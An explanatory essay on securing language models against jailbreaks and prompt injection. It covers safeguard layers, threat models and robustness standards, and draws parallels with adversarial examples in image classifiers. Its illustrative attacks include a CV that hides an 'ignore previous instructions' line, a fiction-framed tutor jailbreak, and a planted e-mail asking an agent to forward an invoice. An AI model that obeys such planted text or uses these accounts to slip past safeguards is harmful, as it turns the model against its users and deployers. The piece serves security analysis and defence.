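# Can Language Models Be Made Secure Against Hostile Prompts?

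## How language models are instructed and attacked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what should come after the text it already has. Companies build chatbots, search tools and automated assistants on such models, and people direct them in ordinary language instead of code. This is convenient but makes the models less secure, because anyone who can place text where a model will process it can try to steer the model against the developer that trained it, the deployer that built a product on it, or the person using the product. Attackers have so far kept finding new prompts that work against leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts. Specialists disagree about whether better engineering can stop attackers from finding more.

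### One sequence of tokens

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, short units of text that are often a word or part of one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, so that it behaves like an assistant. The model still produces an answer by computing which token is likely to follow the sequence so far, adding one, and repeating until the answer is complete.

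A product built on a model assembles that sequence from several sources. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, illustrates this with a financial assistant. The deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first: "You are a helpful financial assistant. Be concise." The conversation follows, with a user's question about a company's quarterly income, the model's answer, and a follow-up question about cash flow. The software also searches a database for relevant documents, such as the company's results announcements, and copies them in. The model receives all of this as one string of text.

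Developers insert role tags, special markers that open and close each stretch of text, to show where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual set, with one tag each for the system prompt, the user, the model's answers, its private reasoning, and material returned by tools such as a web browser. The tags also encode rank. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should use a web page as information without following instructions in it. But the tags sit in the same sequence as everything else, and the model learns to follow them only through training. Some security specialists think nobody can fully repair this weakness.

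The arrangement matters most for agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent issues a command, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the sequence before the model predicts its next step. Every e-mail or web page the agent opens becomes part of its input, including anything a stranger has written there.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person talking to the model, who tries to get around limits set by the developer or deployer. For example, a deployer might tell a homework tutor to give hints but never give answers. A pupil jailbreaks the tutor by getting it to write a short story in which a teacher reads out the answer to question four.

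In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the attack harms the recruiter, an innocent user of the product.

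The two attacks call for different defences. A company can suspend a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but the author of a malicious web page has no account to suspend. The attacks also do different kinds of damage. A jailbreak mostly produces output that the developer wanted to withhold, such as text or code. An injection lets the attacker use whatever powers the user has given the model, so David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

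Writers often confuse "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking", as the software developer Willison (2024) complained, and the technical literature is not much more consistent. NIST applies "direct prompt injection" to some attacks by the user. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted role, such as the system prompt. A success rate for "prompt injection" in one paper may therefore measure what another paper calls jailbreaking.

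### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades when discussing the cybersecurity limits on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the safeguards block only as a precaution and that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the attacker doesn't need a new technique for each request. Breadth matters most when an attack takes several steps because, as Anthropic notes in a later post on the same safeguards, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

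The line between narrow and universal jailbreaks is partly a matter of convention. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences, defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Testers had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. An attack that reliably succeeded on six of the eight would be universal under the written definition, but it would not contradict the paper's headline result that no attack on the final system drew fully detailed answers to all eight. A report of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions an attack had to answer, and how well.

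### The layers of defence

A commercial product surrounds the model with several safeguards, which use different information and act at different times. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the common ones in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

| Safeguard | What it has to go on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole sequence that the model receives | While the model composes its answer |
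| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the model answers |
| Output classifier | The answer, in some designs together with the prompt | As the answer appears, with the power to cut it off |
| Monitoring | Logs of many conversations | Mostly afterwards, though some systems can halt activity under way |
| Account controls | The customer's identity, purpose and record | Before access, and again after a violation |

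In the second stage of training, developers teach a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so the model may still answer a request that an attacker has rephrased or broken into steps.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that check for harmful content. Anthropic's earlier design used one classifier for prompts and another that checked answers without their prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, first checks the prompt, then checks the answer alongside it as the answer is generated, a batch of tokens at a time.

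Running a capable classifier on every exchange is expensive (the earlier design added 23% to computing costs), so the newer system works in two stages. A probe, which is a very simple classifier that takes the model's internal computations as input, screens all the traffic with almost no extra computation. Only the exchanges it flags go on to a more accurate check. Because a flag leads to this second check rather than a refusal, the developers can set the probe to flag exchanges on weak evidence.

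Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that a check on a single exchange will miss. Someone can spread a harmful project over several conversations or accounts so that no single part looks wrong. Stored logs let a provider search for the pattern later, but they reduce users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model and lost some customer goodwill as a result. Human reviewers can handle ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and they also have to read what users wrote.

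Account controls depend more on who the customer is than on the text. A developer can verify identities, close accounts, or offer different versions of a model to different people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Before launching its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI also planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, in addition to refusal training and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

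Developers call this stacking "defence in depth". If three checks each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But that independence is doubtful. NIST warns that detection systems may share failures with the models they monitor, and if the same trick fooled all three checks, they would protect against it no better than one.

Most of the stack also depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without the classifiers and monitoring. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but further training can undo it, sometimes with a few dozen examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The developer also cannot recall the model once it is released, as Bengio and colleagues stress, because other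 people still have copies.

### False positives

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. A classifier typically scores each exchange, and the safeguard blocks those that score above a threshold the developer sets. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so a lower threshold blocks more of both.

Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its own systems. Their requests to a model look like an attacker's. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, and the model can't verify either from a prompt. Anthropic therefore has Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. It also blocks a large fraction of requests that it considers low-risk, including research tests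 of encryption protocols, and accepts that the classifiers will block some ordinary debugging.

Anthropic knowingly blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A slightly successful jailbreak lands inside the margin and gains the attacker little, but programmers have more of their harmless requests blocked. After the government's intervention in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier against one reported jailbreak and acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

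A safeguard that blocks only a tiny share of traffic can still block mostly legitimate exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues report that their first-generation classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and that the newer system flags 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. If ten exchanges in that million were harmful and the newer system caught them all, the other 490 it blocked would be legitimate.

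The same figures are evidence that the trade-off can improve, since the newer system blocked less and also held up better against testers. Tightening any given classifier still blocks more legitimate work, and how much more depends on the subject. These classifiers guard against questions about weapons of mass destruction, a subject few customers have reason to come near. A cybersecurity classifier on a model that people use all day for programming would risk blocking far more legitimate work.

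### Threat models

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Security engineers specify this in a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. NIST lists four aims an attacker may have: disrupting a service, corrupting its results, extracting private information, and getting a system to assist with forbidden uses. It treats attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. An attacker might be able to send prompts, alter documents that a model will later process, tamper with its training data, or modify the model itself.

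Attackers differ in how much they know about the system, and the main division is between white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, including its parameters. They can calculate on their own machine how a change in the prompt would shift the model's output, and run a program that searches for a prompt that works, without being monitored or risking the loss of an account. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and study the responses. On a hosted service, each attempt has to pass the provider's safeguards and may be logged. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

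An attack developed on an open-weight model can also work against a closed one, so someone with only a customer account for the closed model may be able to develop the attack on a downloaded model first.

Researchers study white-box attacks largely to find the worst case, even where no real attacker has that much access. Black-box tests are closer to what a hosted product faces, though NIST cautions that evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. A claim of security is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of attacker. For example, a classifier might stop attacks by almost every customer of a hosted service but be irrelevant to someone who has the weights and runs the model without it.

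Experts disagree about how far these defences can go. David C argues that robustness against prompt injection is unattainable because a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Cunningham and colleagues grant that no defence is perfectly robust, but they treat robustness as an engineering target and argue that developers can come close enough for practical use by making successful attacks rare and expensive.

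## What it would mean to close an attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed it input. For a product built on a language model, that includes the chat box and every document, e-mail and web page the model processes. The product exists to process these inputs, so closing the surface can't mean removing them. It has to mean that hostile input does no harm, or acceptably little. David C disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues partly over which of these two standards to require.

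### Five standards

The table gives five standards, roughly from strongest to weakest. M(x) is the output that the model and its safeguards produce for an input x. It varies from run to run, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. H(y) is 1 if the output y is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

| Standard | What it requires | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | No input at all produces a harmful output | Pr[H(M(x)) = 1] = 0 for every x |
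| Bounded | No input within a specified set B produces one | Pr[H(M(x)) = 1] = 0 for every x in B |
| Statistical | Harmful outputs are no more common than a rate ε, on inputs drawn from a distribution D | Pr[H(M(x)) = 1] ≤ ε for x drawn from D |
| Budgeted | No attacker with a budget b succeeds with probability above δ | Pr[A succeeds] ≤ δ for every attacker A whose costs are at most b |
| Containment | The system takes no forbidden action, even if the attacker dictates everything the model outputs | S(y) contains nothing from F, for every y |

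Testing can refute the total standard with a single counterexample but can never establish it. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) presents a program that takes one prompt and searches the model's possible responses for a harmful one. Anyone can verify a harmful response if the program finds one, but a failed search is evidence only about the responses it explored. The total standard also covers every prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens, so only a proof could establish it. Taken literally, the standard also counts trivial failures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper sceptical of progress in this field, point out that a user can paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful weakness.

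In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved a bounded guarantee for a filter against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding tokens to it. Their procedure deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt if the filter would have caught the original. With d set to 20 and Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was guaranteed to catch 92% of a set of harmful requests, and it passed 97% of harmless ones.

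The 92% is the filter's accuracy on undisguised requests, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. The number of checks also grows quickly for larger sets of attacks. For up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt, the procedure needs 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter those tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100, the procedure has to try every way of deleting up to 20 tokens, which takes more than 10^20 checks. Rando and colleagues doubt that a meaningful set can be chosen for jailbreaks. Researchers on image recognition limit how much an attacker may change each pixel, so that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent limit, because a forbidden answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt looked like.

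Some newer guarantees are explicitly probabilistic. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Earlier analysis assumed that an attack always fails once the alterations change enough characters in the text the attacker added. The 2025 paper assumes only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε in that case. This assumption is more believable, but someone has to estimate ε, and an estimate based on known attacks may not hold for a new one.

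Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the statistical approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the chance that each query in a small test would produce a dangerous output, and used the highest of these estimates to predict the highest in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt, but real attackers look for inputs that the tests missed. A low failure rate on D is therefore much better evidence about accidents and casual misuse than about a determined attack.

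The budgeted standard specifies the attacker's resources, which might be counted in money, hours, queries or accounts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a test report from September 2026, describes an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the model, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and rewind the conversation to try another route. However, meeting the standard means withstanding every attacker within the budget, including any that didn't take part in the test.

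In tests reported in the same system card, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan planted instructions in coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the prompt injection detectors switched off, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. A version of the attacker with longer and more varied training made the same number of attempts, and 56.87% succeeded. All the successes in both tests came through the older model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. A budget that counted only attempts would treat the two attackers as equal, so a budget should also include preparation.

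Containment assumes that the attacker has already beaten the model. S(y) is the set of actions that the surrounding software carries out when the model outputs y, and F is the set of forbidden actions. For example, if the software can't delete files, no prompt can make the assistant delete one. Containment's place at the bottom of the list is awkward because it makes the harshest assumption about the attacker but covers only actions that a designer can specify in advance and that software can block.

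For text outputs, whether an attack surface is closed depends on H, and judges disagree about it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, has the judge compare the answer with the attacker's original request, because the disguised prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted. Even then, the results depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% on an informal manual review. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a blind human audit in which 14% of the jailbreaks flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge.

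### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A defence that almost always works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01%, that chance is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99% after about 46,000. To hold an attacker with 10,000 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the defender would have to reduce p to about one in a million.

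The defender can also limit N. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that the provider notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until shut out then has a roughly p/(p + 0.01) chance of succeeding, which is about 1% when p = 0.01%. But if the attacker can open 100 accounts, and the chances on each are independent, the overall chance is back to 63%. Making accounts hard to replace can therefore matter as much as making the model harder to fool.

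Attempts usually aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If one prompt in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.01%. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 10,000 times still has only a 0.01% chance of success, while an attacker who picks a prompt at random for each of 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance.

In Anthropic's coding tests, some scenarios were much harder to break than others, and the successful attempts were concentrated in the easier ones. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 had had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40. The original attacker broke 31. Against Claude Opus 5 with the injection detectors on, 0.39% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would break about 22 scenarios, but the attacker broke 11.

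Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modeled this by letting the success probability vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The share of requests that have yielded no harmful answer after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller if more requests are nearly immune. If α is 0.5, the attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve that share. If every request had the same success probability, the share would fall much faster. For example, if 10% of requests were left after some number of attempts, doubling that number would leave 1%.

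Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict attack success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than a rival on a single attempt but more successful by 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for attackers who keep trying.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the model produced some harmful behaviours on nearly every attempt and many others not once in 100 attempts. A single Beta curve couldn't represent both groups. The model might still produce the behaviours in the second group, since zero successes in 100 independent attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 3.6%.

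Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may have better odds than earlier ones, in which case the formula understates the risk. Once someone finds a prompt that works, they can reuse it or publish it. Outcomes are linked across victims as well. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it works on. If a thousand companies use the same assistant, their risks are closer to one shared risk than to a thousand independent ones, at least until the developer blocks the attack.

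### Three meanings of "never"

People who say that developers will never secure language models may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

People who say an attack surface can't be closed may mean that closing it is provably impossible. A proof of this applies only to the standard and the kind of system it defines. A theorem that some input always defeats a model would rule out the total standard for models of that kind, but it wouldn't establish whether finding the input costs ten dollars or ten billion. It also wouldn't rule out containment, which a system can achieve even if an attacker defeats the model.

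People who say an attack surface can't be closed may mean that nobody has managed it so far. Rando and colleagues make a strong case based on past failures. Even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, and they argue that language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. I would treat this as a reason for pessimism about quick fixes, but unlike a proof of impossibility, it doesn't rule out that a new idea could work.

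Or they may mean that closing the attack surface would sacrifice too much usefulness. A system that refuses every request meets the total standard but is useless, so each standard also needs a condition on usefulness, such as giving useful answers to at least 95% of legitimate requests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that defences with provable guarantees often require more computation and make models less useful.

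How much legitimate use it is acceptable to lose depends on what the use is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, think it reasonable for developers to refuse all requests for nude images, since a model can't tell whether the person depicted consented, but hard to justify refusing all requests for e-mails to stop fraudulent ones. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons for the blocked work. Deciding that a loss is unacceptable is partly a value judgement, and the decision can change when better classifiers reduce the loss.

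### When the text doesn't settle whether it is harmful

So far H has depended on the output, or at most on the output and the request, but often that isn't enough. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of 1,000 different people asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and a few may want to hurt someone. As with penetration testing, the model can't tell from the text who is asking.

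We can write harm as H(y, c), where c is the context, including who is asking and why. The same answer might then have H = 0 for a worried parent and H = 1 for a poisoner. The model receives the same input x from both, so it is equally likely to give either of them the answer. If it ever gives the answer to the parent, it will sometimes give it to the poisoner too. Under this definition, a model that ever answers the question provably can't meet the total standard, and making the model cleverer wouldn't help unless it also had more information.

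Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing. A phishing e-mail may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model never receives. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, such as in e-mail scanners. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some measures belong in the model.

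A developer can keep the total standard by applying it to a list of outputs that the model must not give to anyone, rather than to harm. Anthropic reasons this way about the gravest risks and wants the model to decline even if only one user in a million could use the answer to cause harm. It wants the model to share basic information about household chemicals, because that information is useful and easy to find, but to hesitate more over a request for detailed instructions. The model can apply such a list from text alone, but the list blocks some legitimate uses and misses harmful tasks that an attacker has split into innocent parts.

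Kumar and colleagues' procedure guarantees only that a bounded number of added tokens can't get a request past a filter that would otherwise have rejected it, whether or not the rejection was correct. But if the filter allows the parent's question, it also allows the same question from the poisoner, who doesn't need to add any tokens.

The statistical standard adapts more easily because D can be a distribution over pairs of messages and contexts. The developer then chooses one policy for all 1,000 people and asks how often it leads to harm. That rate depends on who the customers are as well as on the model, and it could rise if malicious users learned that the model was helpful.

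The budgeted standard works best when a program can check whether an attack succeeded. In Anthropic's 400-call test, the attacker has to achieve a concrete goal in an isolated environment, such as encrypting a victim's files, so nobody has to judge whether a passage of text is harmful. But an authorised security tester might want the same result. Account controls can supply some of the context needed to distinguish the tester from an attacker.

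Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's e-mail, and one sender asks it to forward the March invoice to a new address. The sender may be the supplier's new bookkeeper or a thief who wants the account details, and again the words could be identical. The difference from the question about chemicals is that the assistant is working for a user who can settle the matter by saying whether they want the invoice sent. This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, a limit they acknowledge.

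Containment is useful here, though it doesn't help with the question about chemicals, where the answer itself is dangerous. The deployer can block the software from sending attachments to any address the user hasn't approved. That rule holds even if a planted message has taken complete control of the model, because the software checks the address without interpreting the message. But the user has to approve the real bookkeeper before the invoice goes out, and might approve the thief by mistake. A thief who has broken into an approved mailbox would still get the invoice.

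## The argument from adversarial examples in image recognition

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "cat" or "horse". Attackers can make most classifiers give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have been trying to prevent this since 2013 and haven't succeeded. Pessimists expect language models to remain vulnerable too, because they are also neural networks trained on examples and they accept a much greater variety of inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worried that securing large general-purpose models may be impractical or impossible, since there is no strong defence for even a simple set of test pictures.

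The record of defending image classifiers against adversarial examples is nearly as bad as the pessimists say. The case for extending that pessimism to text is weaker, because the theorems behind it rest on assumptions that may not hold for text, and because a deployed language model can have defences that an image classifier usually lacks.

### The record on images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for pictures altered to make a network mislabel them. They used a program to search for the smallest change to a correctly labelled picture that would make the network give it a different label of their choosing. They succeeded with every picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label pictures of other things "ostrich" by changing pixel values by an average of about 0.65%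 of their range.

Random noise causes far fewer errors in image classifiers than adversarial changes do. In one experiment, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A classifier can therefore do well on tests with random noise and still fail against anyone who looks for its weak points. The adversarial digits also caused errors in networks they weren't designed for, at rates between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

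Researchers proposed many defences, but most failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient missing, random or useless. The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by substituting smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness. They completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

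Both defences that survived used adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The table shows the results for four of the others.

| Defence | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding the pixel values, combined with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
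| Transforming the picture before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 33% | 0% |

Adding the pixel recoding to adversarial training actually left the network weaker than adversarial training alone.

Defences have improved slowly since then. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In its main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The best model from 2019 scored 59.5%, and the best from 2024, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 73.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.3% for another 2024 model, but *RobustBench* lists that model at 73.1%.

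Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models in this test, none newer than 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have moved on to other problems. The top scores in Croce and colleagues' list are lower on harder tests, at 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 59.7% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes but lets the attacker make changes only half as large. An undefended network that labels 76.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly gets none right under attack.

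Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their own training runs and predicted that, even with larger models and more training data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That makes scaling up current methods impractical, but it doesn't rule out a better method.

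### Concentration of measure

Some theorists think that the failures follow from geometry. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, illustrate this with a sphere. A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and for simplicity we can suppose that all pictures lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Take a region that covers half the surface and widen it by a distance ε along its border. If ε is 0.1, about six degrees of arc, the widened region covers 55% of an ordinary three-dimensional sphere. In n dimensions, the share it covers is at least

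1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. With n = 3,072 and the same ε, the widened region covers all but about one in seven million points. This is an example of concentration of measure. In high dimensions, nearly the whole surface of a sphere lies close to any boundary that divides it in half. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when widened, so the bound also holds for any other region that covers at least half.

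Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to no more than half the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so widening their region by 0.1 takes in nearly all the cat region. If cat pictures are spread evenly over the sphere, a random one is almost certainly either mislabelled already or within 0.1 of a point with a different label. The proof assumes almost nothing about the classifier, so better training wouldn't help.

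The result assumes a lot about the pictures. The full theorem multiplies the exponential term by V, the highest density of cat pictures anywhere on the sphere relative to an even spread. If all cat pictures fitted into a ten-millionth of the sphere, V would be at least ten million, and the guarantee at ε = 0.1 would disappear. A larger ε would restore it, but nobody knows V for real photographs. The result also depends on how one measures a change. On a cube, a more natural shape for pixel values from 0 to 1, the main bound gives no guarantee for the small per-pixel changes that RobustBench allows.

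Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a larger input space doesn't by itself make a classifier easier to fool. Replacing every pixel of a picture with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. The change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles in length, but so does the length of the picture, so the attacker gains nothing. In their experiments, classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than classifiers of enlarged handwritten digits with about the same number of pixel values, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the photographs. The variety of text is therefore a better argument for the pessimists than the number of possible prompts.

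Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from a classifier's mistakes instead of its labels. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. If the inputs are concentrated, at least half of them lie near a mistake, and nearly all of them lie near that half. An attacker can then turn almost any input into a mistake with a change whose size grows only as the square root of n. This theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues' version still would, because it counts any change of label as a success for the attacker, even if the altered picture really shows something else.

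One case of Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem looks relevant to text because it covers inputs made of n separate parts and measures a change by how many parts the attacker replaces. For a document of 10,000 tokens, the square root of n is 100, so, ignoring constants, replacing about 1% of the tokens might be enough. But this case requires the parts to be statistically independent, and the tokens in real text depend heavily on one another, which is why a language model can predict them. Applying the general result to text would require evidence that real prompts are concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not settle whether even real images are concentrated.

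### Limits on what training can find

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with unlimited computing time needs relatively few examples to find a robust classifier if one exists. The paper then constructed a task on which a simple linear rule quickly learns to classify ordinary inputs. A robust classifier also exists for this task, but no efficient "statistical query" algorithm, which learns from averages over the data instead of from individual examples, can learn one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructed a task on which learning a robust classifier is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, even though one exists that tolerates changes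 about as large as the inputs themselves.

Mathematicians designed these tasks to be hard. The theorems do not show whether recognising cats or harmful requests is hard in the same way.

Making a classifier more robust may also make it less accurate. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this trade-off may be inevitable and not just a flaw in current training methods. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) summarises their explanation as the claim that high accuracy and high robustness require different features of the data. For example, suppose one feature of a picture indicates the correct label 95% of the time and is too pronounced for an attacker to reverse, while thousands of fainter features are each only slightly correlated with the correct label. A classifier that averages the faint features can be right almost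 every time, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each of them a little. A robust classifier has to rely on the pronounced feature, so it is right only 95% of the time. This conclusion depends on the data having that structure. If the pronounced feature always indicated the correct label, a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's errors under attack into ordinary errors and boundary errors. A boundary error occurs when the classifier labels a picture correctly until an attacker pushes it across a nearby boundary. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model has an ordinary error rate of 6.3%, and the attack adds boundary errors on another 20.0% of pictures, so about three-quarters of its errors under attack are boundary errors.

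Bunzel compared the accuracy of defended models with that of undefended models of the same design or, in about half the comparisons, a similar one. The defended models were less accurate on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on the main CIFAR-10 test, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. In two of the four tests, one defended model was slightly more accurate than its undefended match.

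For a language model, the comparable drawback is that it refuses more legitimate requests. The newer classifiers were more robust than Cunningham and colleagues' first ones and also led to fewer of these refusals, so the first ones can't have been the best possible.

### Human vision as evidence that robustness is possible

People label most adversarial pictures correctly, which suggests that robust vision is possible. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model got wrong after AutoAttack had altered them. Average human accuracy was 90.5%, assuming that people would also correctly label the 7,371 pictures that the model got right. This is close to the level at which the team expected larger models to stop improving.

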